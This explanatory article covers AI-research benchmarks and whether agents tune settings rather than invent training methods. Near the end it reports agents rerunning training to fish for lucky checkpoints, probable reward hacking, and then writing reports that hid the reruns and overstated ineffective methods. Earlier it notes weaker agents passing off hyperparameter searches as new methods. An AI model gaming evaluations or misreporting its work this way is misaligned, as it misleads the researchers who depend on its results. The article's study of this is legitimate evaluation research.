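# Benchmarks of open-ended research for AI agents, and whether agents tune hyperparameters instead of changing the method

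## Training procedures, hyperparameters and research agents

In benchmarks of open-ended research, an AI agent receives a working procedure for training a model and has to come up with a better one. An agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs experiments on its own over many steps. It works inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Benchmark designers want to know whether an agent can find a new training method. But an agent can also raise its score by adjusting numbers already in the procedure, and several groups have reported that agents mostly do this, including the MLGym team in early 2025.

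### A training run, step by step

A training procedure is everything that turns data and an initial model into a trained model. Take a small language model. Its data are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model itself is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start at more or less random values. Training then repeats one short cycle thousands of times:

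1. The program draws a batch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in it.
2. The loss condenses those probabilities into one number, which training makes small. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy: the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. The program computes the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little.
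4. The update rule turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The plainest rule is: new θ = θ − η·g, where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.

The steps have to be small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. A model can do well on its training text by memorizing it, so the program also computes the loss on text held back from training. This validation loss determines the result of most of the contests described below. It varies slightly between runs because the starting weights and other random choices differ. The seed is the number that fixes those choices.

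In practice people use more elaborate update rules than the one above. AdamW, the usual choice for years, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, which gives every weight its own step size. Muon is newer and works on whole matrices of weights. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes Muon as averaging recent gradients into a matrix G and then approximately replacing G = USVᵀ with UVᵀ. This evens out the strengths of the different directions in the matrix, so that a few strong ones don't dominate the step.

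### Changing a setting and changing the method

A hyperparameter is a number supplied to the training procedure, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps. Raising the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.025 may speed up training or make it unstable, but the procedure still uses the same formula and the model still learns to predict the next token.

Suppose the researcher instead leaves the learning rate unchanged and adds a term to the loss, making it L = L₁ + λ·L₂, where L₁ measures the model's error in predicting the next token and L₂ measures its error in predicting the token after that. The new term changes the direction of the gradient, and the model has to learn something that the old loss ignored. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a suite of ten such research tasks, also distinguishes edits by which part of the procedure they change, regardless of their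 size.

The first edit is a tuning change, which alters how a run is executed (its settings, its length, the checkpoint kept at the end or the model's capacity) but not what the model learns or how it learns. The second is a method change, which alters the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule or the training data. The two are hard to separate in practice because a method change usually introduces new hyperparameters to tune. Here the new hyperparameter is λ, the weight of the extra term, and a badly chosen λ can make a good idea look bad.

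### Hyperparameter search

Researchers automated hyperparameter tuning long before language models could write code. A search program needs only a list of hyperparameters, a range for each and a score from every trial. Random search draws each setting at random from its range, regardless of earlier results, and keeps the best trial. Two well-known methods use earlier results to choose new settings. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) sorts past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how the settings are distributed in each group, and proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare in the other. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. The mean is the current best guess, a step size sets the width, and a covariance matrix records which hyperparameters tend to do well when they change together. As scores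 come in, the program shifts the distribution towards the better candidates and reshapes it. Neither method can read the training code or propose anything outside its list.

### From Kaggle competitions to the training file

The first benchmarks of agents doing machine learning borrowed tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. MLAgentBench, from 2023, has 13 tasks, some from Kaggle and some custom-built. Each comes with a simple solution, and the benchmark measures how often an agent improves on it by at least 10%. *FML-bench* (2025) points out that most of the tasks are single-file scripts.

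OpenAI's much larger successor, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), consists of 75 Kaggle competitions, with 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) allowed for each. The agent submits a file of predictions and receives whatever medal the same score would have earned against the human entrants. The best combination in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model in a harness called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each.

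Chan and colleagues themselves noted that a Kaggle contest comes with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in AI research finding the problem and the metric is often part of the work. Chi and colleagues object that such contests reward clever preparation of the inputs and combining several models, while the agent calls the learning algorithm from a library and never edits it. An agent could therefore win many medals without changing a loss function or producing anything that would improve later training runs.

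In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch*, a small program that lets an AI agent edit the code that trains a small language model. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the whole training procedure, and the agent may edit anything in it, including the learning rate, the optimizer (the code that applies the update rule) and the model's architecture. The third contains plain-language instructions written by a human.

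In each experiment, the agent edits the training file, runs it for exactly five minutes and measures the validation loss in bits per byte of text, so that a change of vocabulary doesn't distort the comparison. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it discards it. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an article for *Fortune*, that an agent ran 700 experiments in Karpathy's own two-day trial and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

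Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated search over models and settings that laboratories had used for years. Karpathy answered that neural architecture search, one branch of AutoML, was far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments.

A comparison from the same month suggests that, on this particular task, it was rather close. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training file, among them the depth of the model, the batch size and four learning rates. They gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time and three seeds. From a starting score of about 0.991 bits per byte, the methods reached these averages (lower is better):

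| Method | What it could change | Best score, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | the whole training file | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole training file | 0.9770 |

TPE, which tuned 14 hyperparameters, tied with the Opus 4.6 agent, which was free to rewrite the optimizer. The gap between them is about a tenth of the variation between seeds. Memory explains much of the difference among the other methods, since 56% of the random trials crashed because their model did not fit on the GPU, compared with 11% of TPE's trials. Ferreira and colleagues got their best result, 0.9739, from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could see and override the proposals of CMA-ES. Stronger models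 have come out since, and there may be little to gain beyond tuning in a five-minute run of a model with about 50 million weights. Still, the Opus agent's final score alone does not show whether it found a new method or better hyperparameters.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan started the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024 as a public contest to train a small GPT model as quickly as possible to a validation cross-entropy of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 (a geometric average). Jordan took the target from Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The reproduction took 45 minutes to train on eight GPUs.

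On the wall-clock track, the score is time on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Jordan's few rules forbid entrants from altering the stream of training or validation tokens or switching on certain slow compiler options. Because the loss varies with the seed, entrants must also submit enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that their average loss is 3.28 or lower. Entrants may change anything else, so the records come from different kinds of changes. The second record cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, partly with a better learning rate. The third introduced Muon and reached 24.9 minutes. The seventh saved more than a minute by upgrading PyTorch, the underlying software library. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of one stretch in 2025, attributes roughly 19 seconds of savings to changes to the model and its training, and another 9 to pure engineering.

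By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In June, Wang (2026) reported that Recursive, a company that uses AI to improve AI, had cut the time further, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

A more recent track, the optimizer track, removes the engineering by scoring entries on the number of training steps, however long each one takes, so faster code does not improve the score. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and ran agents on the track for two weeks, describes the rules in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The data and the architecture of the 124-million-weight model stay fixed, and entrants may change only the optimizer, its schedule, the initialization and related hyperparameters. Results must again clear a statistical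 threshold, so that nobody can win by rerunning the same code until they get a lucky seed.

A *Leaderboard* for agents working on the track reproduces the starting entries from April 2026, which illustrate both a change of method and hyperparameter tuning. AdamW needed 5,625 steps. Muon, which uses a new update rule, needed 3,600, or 36% fewer. Raising Muon's learning rate from 0.02 to 0.025 and its weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) from 0.01 to 0.0125 reduced the count by a further 3%, to 3,500. By August the human record was 2,600, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

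The 36% needs some care because a comparison between two update rules also depends on how well each was tuned. Wen et al. (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a smaller advantage for Muon and its relatives in a systematic comparison, where they were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

### Why the distinction matters

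Many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume a loop in which AI systems improve the training of their successors, which then do the same job better. Chi and colleagues argue that most of the compounding would have to come from better methods. The chip limits how much faster low-level code can get, and each further reduction in loss from more data takes more data than the last. A better loss function or update rule, however, gets more out of the same computing power in every later run. One example is Muon, an update rule that came out of the speedrun and that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later used.

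A good learning rate usually transfers less well than a new method, and somebody has to search for a new one when the model, the data or the length of the run changes. An algorithm such as TPE can do that search without an agent. If an agent earned its score by tuning, the score shows that it can do the same job, perhaps in fewer trials, but is poor evidence that it could have come up with the Muon optimizer.

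Tuning is still useful. Karpathy's 20 tweaks carried over to a larger model. METR sorted the speedrun's records by how hard the idea behind each was to see, and found that shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. Because the factors multiply, deeper ideas, including Muon, account for only about another 1.5-fold. The shallow group includes library upgrades as well as tuning, so the share from tuning alone is smaller. An agent that only tuned could therefore save a laboratory a lot of time. A new method that works on a small model, meanwhile, may not help a frontier model. The speedrun trains only 124 million weights on eight GPUs, and Wen et al. show that an advantage at one size can mostly disappear at ten times that size.

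## Choosing a problem that tuning alone cannot solve

The designer of a benchmark for new methods first has to establish that a better method exists, or that experts have good reason to expect one, and that the current method falls short of it even with its best hyperparameters. If either condition fails, careful scoring won't help.

Headroom is the improvement known or believed to be possible over the baseline, the procedure the agent starts from. Let B be the baseline's error as supplied, T its error after the best possible tuning, and M the error of the best available method. The headroom then splits into two parts:

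B − M = (B − T) + (T − M)

An agent can improve the result by B − T through tuning alone. The remaining improvement, T − M, requires a change of method and has to be clearly larger than the variation between seeds. A designer who measures B and M but not T cannot tell how much of the total improvement, B − M, could come from tuning.

### Five numbers, one of them wrong

Suppose the training data are the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, where 100 is a recording error. The task is to choose one number, w, that predicts the clean values 1 to 4, and the score is the mean absolute error on those four. The baseline uses squared loss, the average of ½(w − x)² over the five training values. Its gradient is w − 22, because 22 is their mean, so each training step is:

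new w = w + η(22 − w)

Any learning rate η between 0 and 2 eventually brings w to 22, and if η is 2 or above, w never settles. The error at 22 on the clean values is (21 + 20 + 19 + 18)/4 = 19.5. Absolute loss, the average of |w − x|, is smallest at the median, which is 3 and would still be 3 if the wrong value were a million. The error at 3 on the clean values is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.0, and no other single number has a lower error on them.

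An agent can do as well on this task by stopping training early as by changing the loss. A new loss cuts the error from 19.5 to 1.0, and the learning rate cannot change where squared loss converges. But training starts at w = 0 and passes the clean values on its way to 22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lands on 2.2, where the error is (1.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.8)/4 = 1.0, the same as the median's. An agent that can check its error on clean values after each run needs only a handful of trials to find that stopping time.

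The target is also wide, since every w from 2 to 3 has an error of 1.0. A single step with any learning rate from about 0.091 to 0.136 lands in that range. Weight decay can also reach it, because adding ½λw² to the loss moves the point of convergence to 22/(1 + λ), which is 2.2 when λ = 9. So T equals M here, and the part of the headroom that was supposed to need a new method is zero.

The designer might respond by fixing the run at 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, forbidding weight decay and letting the agent edit only the loss. Ordinary squared loss then always reaches 22. But the agent can multiply the squared loss by 0.005, which leaves its minimum where it was and merely shortens every step. After 200 steps w is about 2.1, and the error is 1.0 again. An agent could present this as a new loss function, although it amounts to a lower learning rate. (AdamW, which rescales its steps,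 would largely cancel the trick.)

The problem works better if the designer adds 100 to every value, which makes the training data 101, 102, 103, 104 and 200. The median still has an error of 1.0, but one step from 0 now ends at 12.2, with an error of 90.3. The shrunken loss fails in the same way. Stopping early worked on the first data set only because the clean values happened to lie close to the starting point.

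### The tuning-only control

A designer can look for such shortcuts before releasing a task by running a tuning-only control, in which a search program may change any number the agent could change, but nothing else. The program gets at least as much computing time as the agent will have, and the designer scores its best result on the same final metric. These numbers should include some that are easy to forget, such as the stopping time, the choice of checkpoint and the scale of the initial weights.

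If the control comes close to the best known method, the designer finds out which setting was responsible. They can then hold that setting constant, add test conditions under which it stops helping, or make the tuned version the new baseline, before running the control again. In the five-number task, using the tuned version as the baseline would leave nothing to improve.

A standard search program such as TPE can do the tuning, and so can an agent told to change only hyperparameters. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) evaluates how well agents improve runnable experiments through a sequence of hyperparameter changes. An agent is a tougher control than a search program in one respect, because it can read the code and guess sensible ranges.

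Karpathy's five-minute task is a doubtful test of method discovery, because TPE, a hyperparameter tuning algorithm, tied with an agent free to rewrite everything in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison.

Passing the control is weaker evidence than failing it, since the search may have been too short or the list of settings incomplete. The designer also needs to implement a method known to be better, under the benchmark's own rules, and confirm that it wins. Without this check, the designer can't tell a task with no room for improvement from a very hard one, because every agent scores close to zero on both.

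### Where the problems come from

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest unit, a single component of a machine-learning system, such as a loss function or an optimizer. With everything else fixed, any gain must come from that component, and there are few settings to control.

*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from competitions at machine-learning conferences. In each competition, the winning human entry shows that improvement is possible, and the organizers have already agreed on data and a metric for a question that researchers care about. Published results also show that improvement is possible. *AIRS-Bench* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at Meta, draws 20 tasks from state-of-the-art papers in fields from language modeling to bioinformatics.

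Other designers give the agent a whole research repository. *FML-bench* builds 18 tasks in ten areas, including privacy, fairness and continual learning, each around a recognized baseline in a public codebase, and Chi and colleagues use ten repositories. The agent then has to work out which part of the procedure is limiting the result, as a researcher would. But a repository also has far more settings to tune, so a tuning-only control takes more compute and is more likely to miss good ones.

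Public contests such as Kaggle's or the NanoGPT speedrun have long records of human entries, which show how much improvement people achieved and, for the speedrun, which ideas produced it. But the agent may have read these records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how a designer can avoid this problem by choosing a paper that the agent has never seen.

### MLS-Bench: one component at a time

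Lyu and colleagues released MLS-Bench in May 2026. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas, including language models, robotics and causal reasoning. Each task comes with at least three human methods as baselines, including the strongest one the team could reproduce, and at least three evaluation settings, usually different data sets or models. The agent sees the complete code of the baselines and may edit only a marked region.

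One task resembles the five-number example at full scale. Some training images have wrong labels, and the agent has to find a loss, or a rule for weighting the examples, that still gives good accuracy on clean images. The baselines include generalized cross-entropy, a compromise between ordinary cross-entropy and absolute error. Lyu and colleagues lock the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the batch size into protected ranges across the benchmark, so the agent has little scope to win by stopping early. The agent also has to succeed with three pairs of network and data set, so a setting that works by luck on one pair is less likely to work on all three.

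Agents can still change hyperparameters that belong to the method itself, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers. This is reasonable, since a new optimizer may need a new schedule, but it also lets agents tune within the component.

The team sized each editable region with a rule they call baseline-calibrated scaffolding. The region must be just wide enough to implement every established strong method for the problem. The team rewrites each baseline inside the region and revises the task if the baseline doesn't reproduce its published performance. If a task has to run at a smaller scale than the original research, the baselines must still rank in their published order. These tests establish that known good methods can win under the benchmark's rules, which is the second check described above. They don't show how much tuning alone could improve each baseline.

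A cap on the number of trainable weights also limits how far agents can raise their scores by enlarging the model. Lyu and colleagues removed the cap on four vision and reinforcement-learning tasks. Average scores did not consistently rise, but some agents enlarged the model, and a few of the submissions over the former cap beat the best human method.

#### What the agents scored

In the main experiment, each agent had 20 actions, at most three of them full tests, and no web search. Each agent was instructed to propose a novel algorithm, not tune hyperparameters or make cosmetic changes to a baseline. On each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human baseline averages 42.6 across the benchmark, rather than 50, because different baselines score highest on different metrics and settings.

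| Model | After first test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human baseline | | 42.6 |

The agent's prompt included the code of the best human baseline. An agent that resubmitted that code, against its instructions, would have scored about 42.6, so the new algorithms were on average worse than the code the agents were given. But Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline in optimization (50.1 to 41.3) and robotics (45.6 to 41.7). Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it in three areas, though by only 0.1 points in language models.

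Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents are better at engineering-style tuning than at producing new methods that survive controlled validation. The direct evidence is fairly limited. On four tasks, they replaced the instruction to invent something with one to optimize the existing implementation. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same under both instructions. The other, weaker models did better when they were free to tune, especially after several rounds, so the finding applies mainly to them.

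The two stronger models may have done much the same thing under both instructions, so their equal scores do not show that they are equally good at both jobs. Experts who read the submissions said that Opus 4.6 tended to tune carefully rather than rewrite the architecture, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro made the boldest changes but rarely based them on an explicit hypothesis. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to run hyperparameter searches and present them as new methods.

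The experts also found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines. Lyu and colleagues checked this by measuring how closely each submission's code resembled each baseline. Submissions that resembled stronger baselines scored higher, and the relationship was statistically significant for the three lowest-scoring models. Recombination can still succeed, as it did on a task about normalizing the internal state of a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next in its environment). Qwen 3.6 Plus blended two familiar normalizations and got the cleanest improvement of the five models.

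#### More search, more freedom, more reading

Lyu and colleagues tested whether scores were low only because 20 actions are too few. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on six quick tasks in three ways: 16 independent short attempts, one long attempt with up to 16 tests, and an evolutionary search of 160 model calls that mutated and selected programs. On the simpler tasks, extra attempts often raised the best score, but the gains soon leveled off. On a harder deep-learning task, no attempt reached the human baseline.

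The evolutionary search had access to only two of the three evaluation settings. Its scores on those two held steady or improved, while its score on the hidden setting fell. The same happened when the team trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on feedback from its own experiments. More search made the programs fit the visible settings better, much as the early stop in the five-number task fitted one data set.

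Another experiment let agents decide how to divide their computing budget. On five language-model pretraining tasks, an agent would normally get three full training runs of a model with 345 million weights. Here it could use the compute for the first two on up to 20 smaller tests, choosing the model size and amount of data for each. Most scores fell. GPT-5.4, which used little of the budget, was the only model to improve, while Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and did worse. The experiment shows that the agents were poor at deciding which small experiments would predict a large one. Lyu and colleagues describe their results as showing that more compute alone does not remove the bottleneck, but in this experiment the total compute stayed the same and only its division changed.

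Giving agents more to read also helped only modestly. On nine tasks, the team offered them web search, detailed derivations from the baseline papers, or background from textbooks. Ordinary rounds of testing and editing improved results just as much.

The strongest agents have probably closed much of the gap reported in May, though how much of that improvement came from tuning is unknown. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published scores on MLS-Bench-Lite, a 30-task subset of MLS-Bench, of 49.9 for Claude Fable 5, 48.3 for its own Kimi K3, 46.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores are not directly comparable with the human average of 42.6 because the tasks and harnesses differ.

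#### What the boundary gives away

Marking one component as editable also shows the agent where to look. In the five-number task, an agent that may edit only the loss already knows that the loss is the problem, which makes it much easier to arrive at the median. The title of the wrong-labels task, *Robust Losses for Label-Flip Poisoning*, names both the fault and the part that needs changing. Success on such a task shows that an agent can design a fix for a problem that someone else has identified.

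Letting agents edit more of the code does not by itself fix this. When Lyu and colleagues tried it, the agents often made irrelevant changes and did worse. This fits the view that finding the right place to make a change is a separate skill, which component tasks leave largely untested.

Restricting which code an agent can edit can also hide a good idea. In a task on training language models to work with low-precision weights, GPT-5.4 let the model learn its own rounding scale, but the fixed evaluation code computed a standard scale from the final weights instead of using the learned one. The result was weak, and the expert reviewers could not tell whether the method or the evaluation was to blame.

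### MLRC-Bench: unsolved conference competitions

Zhang and colleagues wanted problems that neither an exhaustive hyperparameter search nor a standard library algorithm could solve. They screened recent competitions with these criteria and kept seven, held between 2022 and 2024. The selection relies on expert judgment, but tuning only the hyperparameters of each baseline would measure how much tuning alone can achieve.

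The team rebuilt each competition as a small repository with a baseline. Agents could edit the folder with the methods but not the evaluation scripts, and the final score came from a hidden test set. It gives the share of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that the agent closed:

score = 100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline)

Zhang and colleagues ran five models in a general-purpose harness called MLAB, usually for up to 50 steps and five hours, and kept the best of eight attempts. The highest average, 9.3%, went to gemini-exp-1206, an experimental model that Google later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro. The average hides large differences between the tasks:

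| Competition | gemini-exp-1206 (%) | Best of the five models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction from satellite data | 43.1 | 47.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Recovering the trigger of a backdoor | 12.9 | 39.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Making a model forget chosen data | 5.6 | 6.2 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Merging language models | 5.0 | 5.0 (Gemini and Claude) |
| Recommending the next product | 0.1 | 3.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
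| Locating actions in video | −0.5 | 0.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Learning new image classes from few examples | −1.1 | −1.1 (Gemini) |

The first two rows account for 86% of Gemini's total, and on the other five tasks it closed less than 2% of the gap on average. Both high scores can be explained without the agent discovering a new method. Zhang and colleagues think agents did well on rainfall because good solutions were easy to find online, as variants of a standard image network called U-Net. In the backdoor task, the baseline did little better than random guessing, so almost any sensible approach would beat it.

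A baseline that weak makes B − M large but gives no information about T. Tuning or a bug fix may then produce a large improvement that looks like a discovery. If a benchmark averages scores across several tasks, one such baseline can also raise the average.

The low scores elsewhere are also ambiguous. They might mean that the tasks require new methods, but these agents, built on models from 2024 and early 2025, also struggled to write working code. Zhang and colleagues found that the Gemini agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running its programs. When they gave GPT-4o ideas from top human entries and papers, its average score fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, although the ideas did raise the chance that at least one of several attempts would close 5% of the gap. An agent can fail a task even when it already has the right method, and such a failure doesn't show whether it could have found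 the method itself.

### Known headroom and known answers

The best proof that a problem has room for a better method is that somebody has already built one. But once that method is public, an agent may remember it from its training data or find it online, as probably happened with the rainfall problem. To reduce this risk, Zhang and colleagues rely partly on winning teams often publishing a report but no code, and they plan to replace old competitions with new ones.

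Lyu and colleagues include the strongest reproducible method among the baselines, so an agent gains nothing by recalling it. However, nobody knows how much improvement is possible beyond that method. An agent that scores below the human baseline has clearly left room for improvement, but one that matches it may have missed a better method, or there may have been none to find within that component. This uncertainty matters more as scores approach 50, because the benchmark then has no known method to show what the agent missed.

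## Withholding a published method and asking agents to find it

A designer can build a benchmark where improvement is known to be possible by taking a recent paper whose method beats a baseline, keeping the data, evaluation and baseline, and removing the method. The agent then has to find a method that works as well. If the agent's model was trained before the paper came out, the answer cannot have been in its training data. Two benchmarks from 2026, ResearchGym and InnovationEval, work this way, and researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh built a similar benchmark from the NanoGPT speedrun in 2025. On all three, agents usually fell well short of the human method, often even after being told what it was.

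### Turning a paper into a task

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) began with 1,387 papers that four leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. The team used basic facts extracted by GPT-5 to discard papers that lacked public code or data or needed too much computing power, then chose five of the remaining 90 by hand. The five deal with learning new image classes without forgetting old ones, reinforcement learning, splitting materials-science text into tokens, matching images with captions, and explaining a model's predictions on time series. Most of them test their method on several data sets, which gives 39 sub-tasks, including one primary sub-task per paper.

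For each paper, the team removed its method from the published code and left the data, the baselines and the evaluation scripts. They then put the method back to confirm that it still reproduced the published scores, apart from small deviations, and checked the remaining files for hints about the method. Agents could search the web, but the team cut off the results at October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

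Putting the withheld method back shows that a known good method can win under the benchmark's rules, but not how far tuning alone could improve the score. The baseline scores come from the original papers, so they depend on how carefully the authors tuned the methods they wanted to beat.

### The method withheld in InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI progress, built InnovationEval around a single paper whose authors tuned the baseline. The paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way to further train a language model on problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises.

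The usual method for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is weighted by its score minus the group's average. If one of four attempts passes, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes every token of the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token of the others less likely, with a weight of −0.25. A program that fails because of one wrong character gets the same penalty on all its tokens, including the correct ones. If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

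SDPO gets a separate signal for each token, in four steps:

1. The model attempts the problem several times.
2. The test environment returns feedback on each attempt, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the training program can use that as feedback instead.
3. The program shows the feedback to the same model and recomputes how probable each token of the original attempt now is. The model doesn't write a new answer.
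4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the revised ones, so that next time it does better without the feedback.

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." If this lowers the probability of the "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1, the signal there is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A token whose probability stays the same gets ln 1 = 0, so the correction applies only to the mistake.

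The loss adds up the disagreement over all positions t in the attempt:

L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pₜ is the model's next-token distribution without the feedback, and qₜ is its distribution with the feedback. The KL divergence between them is zero only when they are equal. The program treats qₜ as fixed when it computes the gradient, because training could otherwise lower the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

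SDPO is clearly a method change because it replaces both the loss and the source of supervision, but it builds on familiar techniques. Researchers already trained models to match a stronger model's probabilities, and already had models revise their work after reading an error message. Hübotter and colleagues combined the two techniques by making the model its own teacher.

The SDPO paper also includes a hyperparameter sweep for GRPO, which is close to a tuning-only control. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% on competitive programming problems with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Across four science subjects and a tool-use task, two models averaged 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. The gains varied by subject. After five hours of training, one of these models scored 80% in chemistry with SDPO and 57% with GRPO, but 53% in biology with SDPO and 56% with GRPO. The share of SDPO's gain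 that an agent recovers therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the benchmark designer picks.

### What the agents produced

Owen and Bye published Epoch's results in October 2026. Epoch tested two agents, one running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. In the science experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, a run took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If Epoch's runs used about the same amount of compute, each agent had enough for roughly 125 of them.

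Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye judged some of the improvement out of scope. When they compared scores at similar wall-clock times and counted only the in-scope improvement, the figure fell to 15%. The correction for time is fair, since the SDPO paper also compares methods after equal training time. Even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

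The improvements that Epoch ruled out came from repeating nearly identical training runs, which both agents did when progress stalled. Repeated runs give random variation more chances to produce a high score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show that both agents recognized that this would inflate their results. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing the work it is supposed to measure), but they can't tell how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. Keeping a checkpoint that scored well by chance is at most a tuning change, and it doesn't improve the next training run.

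Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns briefly and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged the existing work that the agents had used, as shown in the agents' reasoning. Anyone who relied on the write-ups would have credited both agents with a new and effective method.

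GPT-5 did no better on ResearchGym, where it had a much smaller budget. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran it three times on each paper, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the baseline on the primary sub-task in one of the 15 runs, and completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average. Giving the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. The table gives one of the main metrics for each paper (higher is better).

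| Problem and metric | Best of three GPT-5 runs | Baseline | Withheld method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes, accuracy (%) | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Materials-science tokens, micro-F1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Matching images to captions, recall (%) | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining time series, CPD | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Reinforcement learning, average return | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

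In four of the five rows, the withheld method beats the baseline by less than 5%. The design guarantees only that a gain as large as the published one is possible, and here that gain is often small. On time series, the difference is 0.015, only slightly more than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.013.

A ratio of scores is also misleading when the withheld method improves little on the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of the withheld method. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 98.5% on learning new image classes, slightly below the supplied baseline's score of about 99%.

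#### The run that beat a published solution

The one successful run was on time series. CPD measures how much a model's prediction changes when one removes the data points that an explanation rates as most important. The benchmark uses two versions of this metric. On one, the agent scored 0.589, 27% higher than the published method. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the published method (0.602). The 11.5% improvement over the baseline that Garikaparthi and colleagues report works out as the average of a 31% gain on the first version and an 8% loss on the second.

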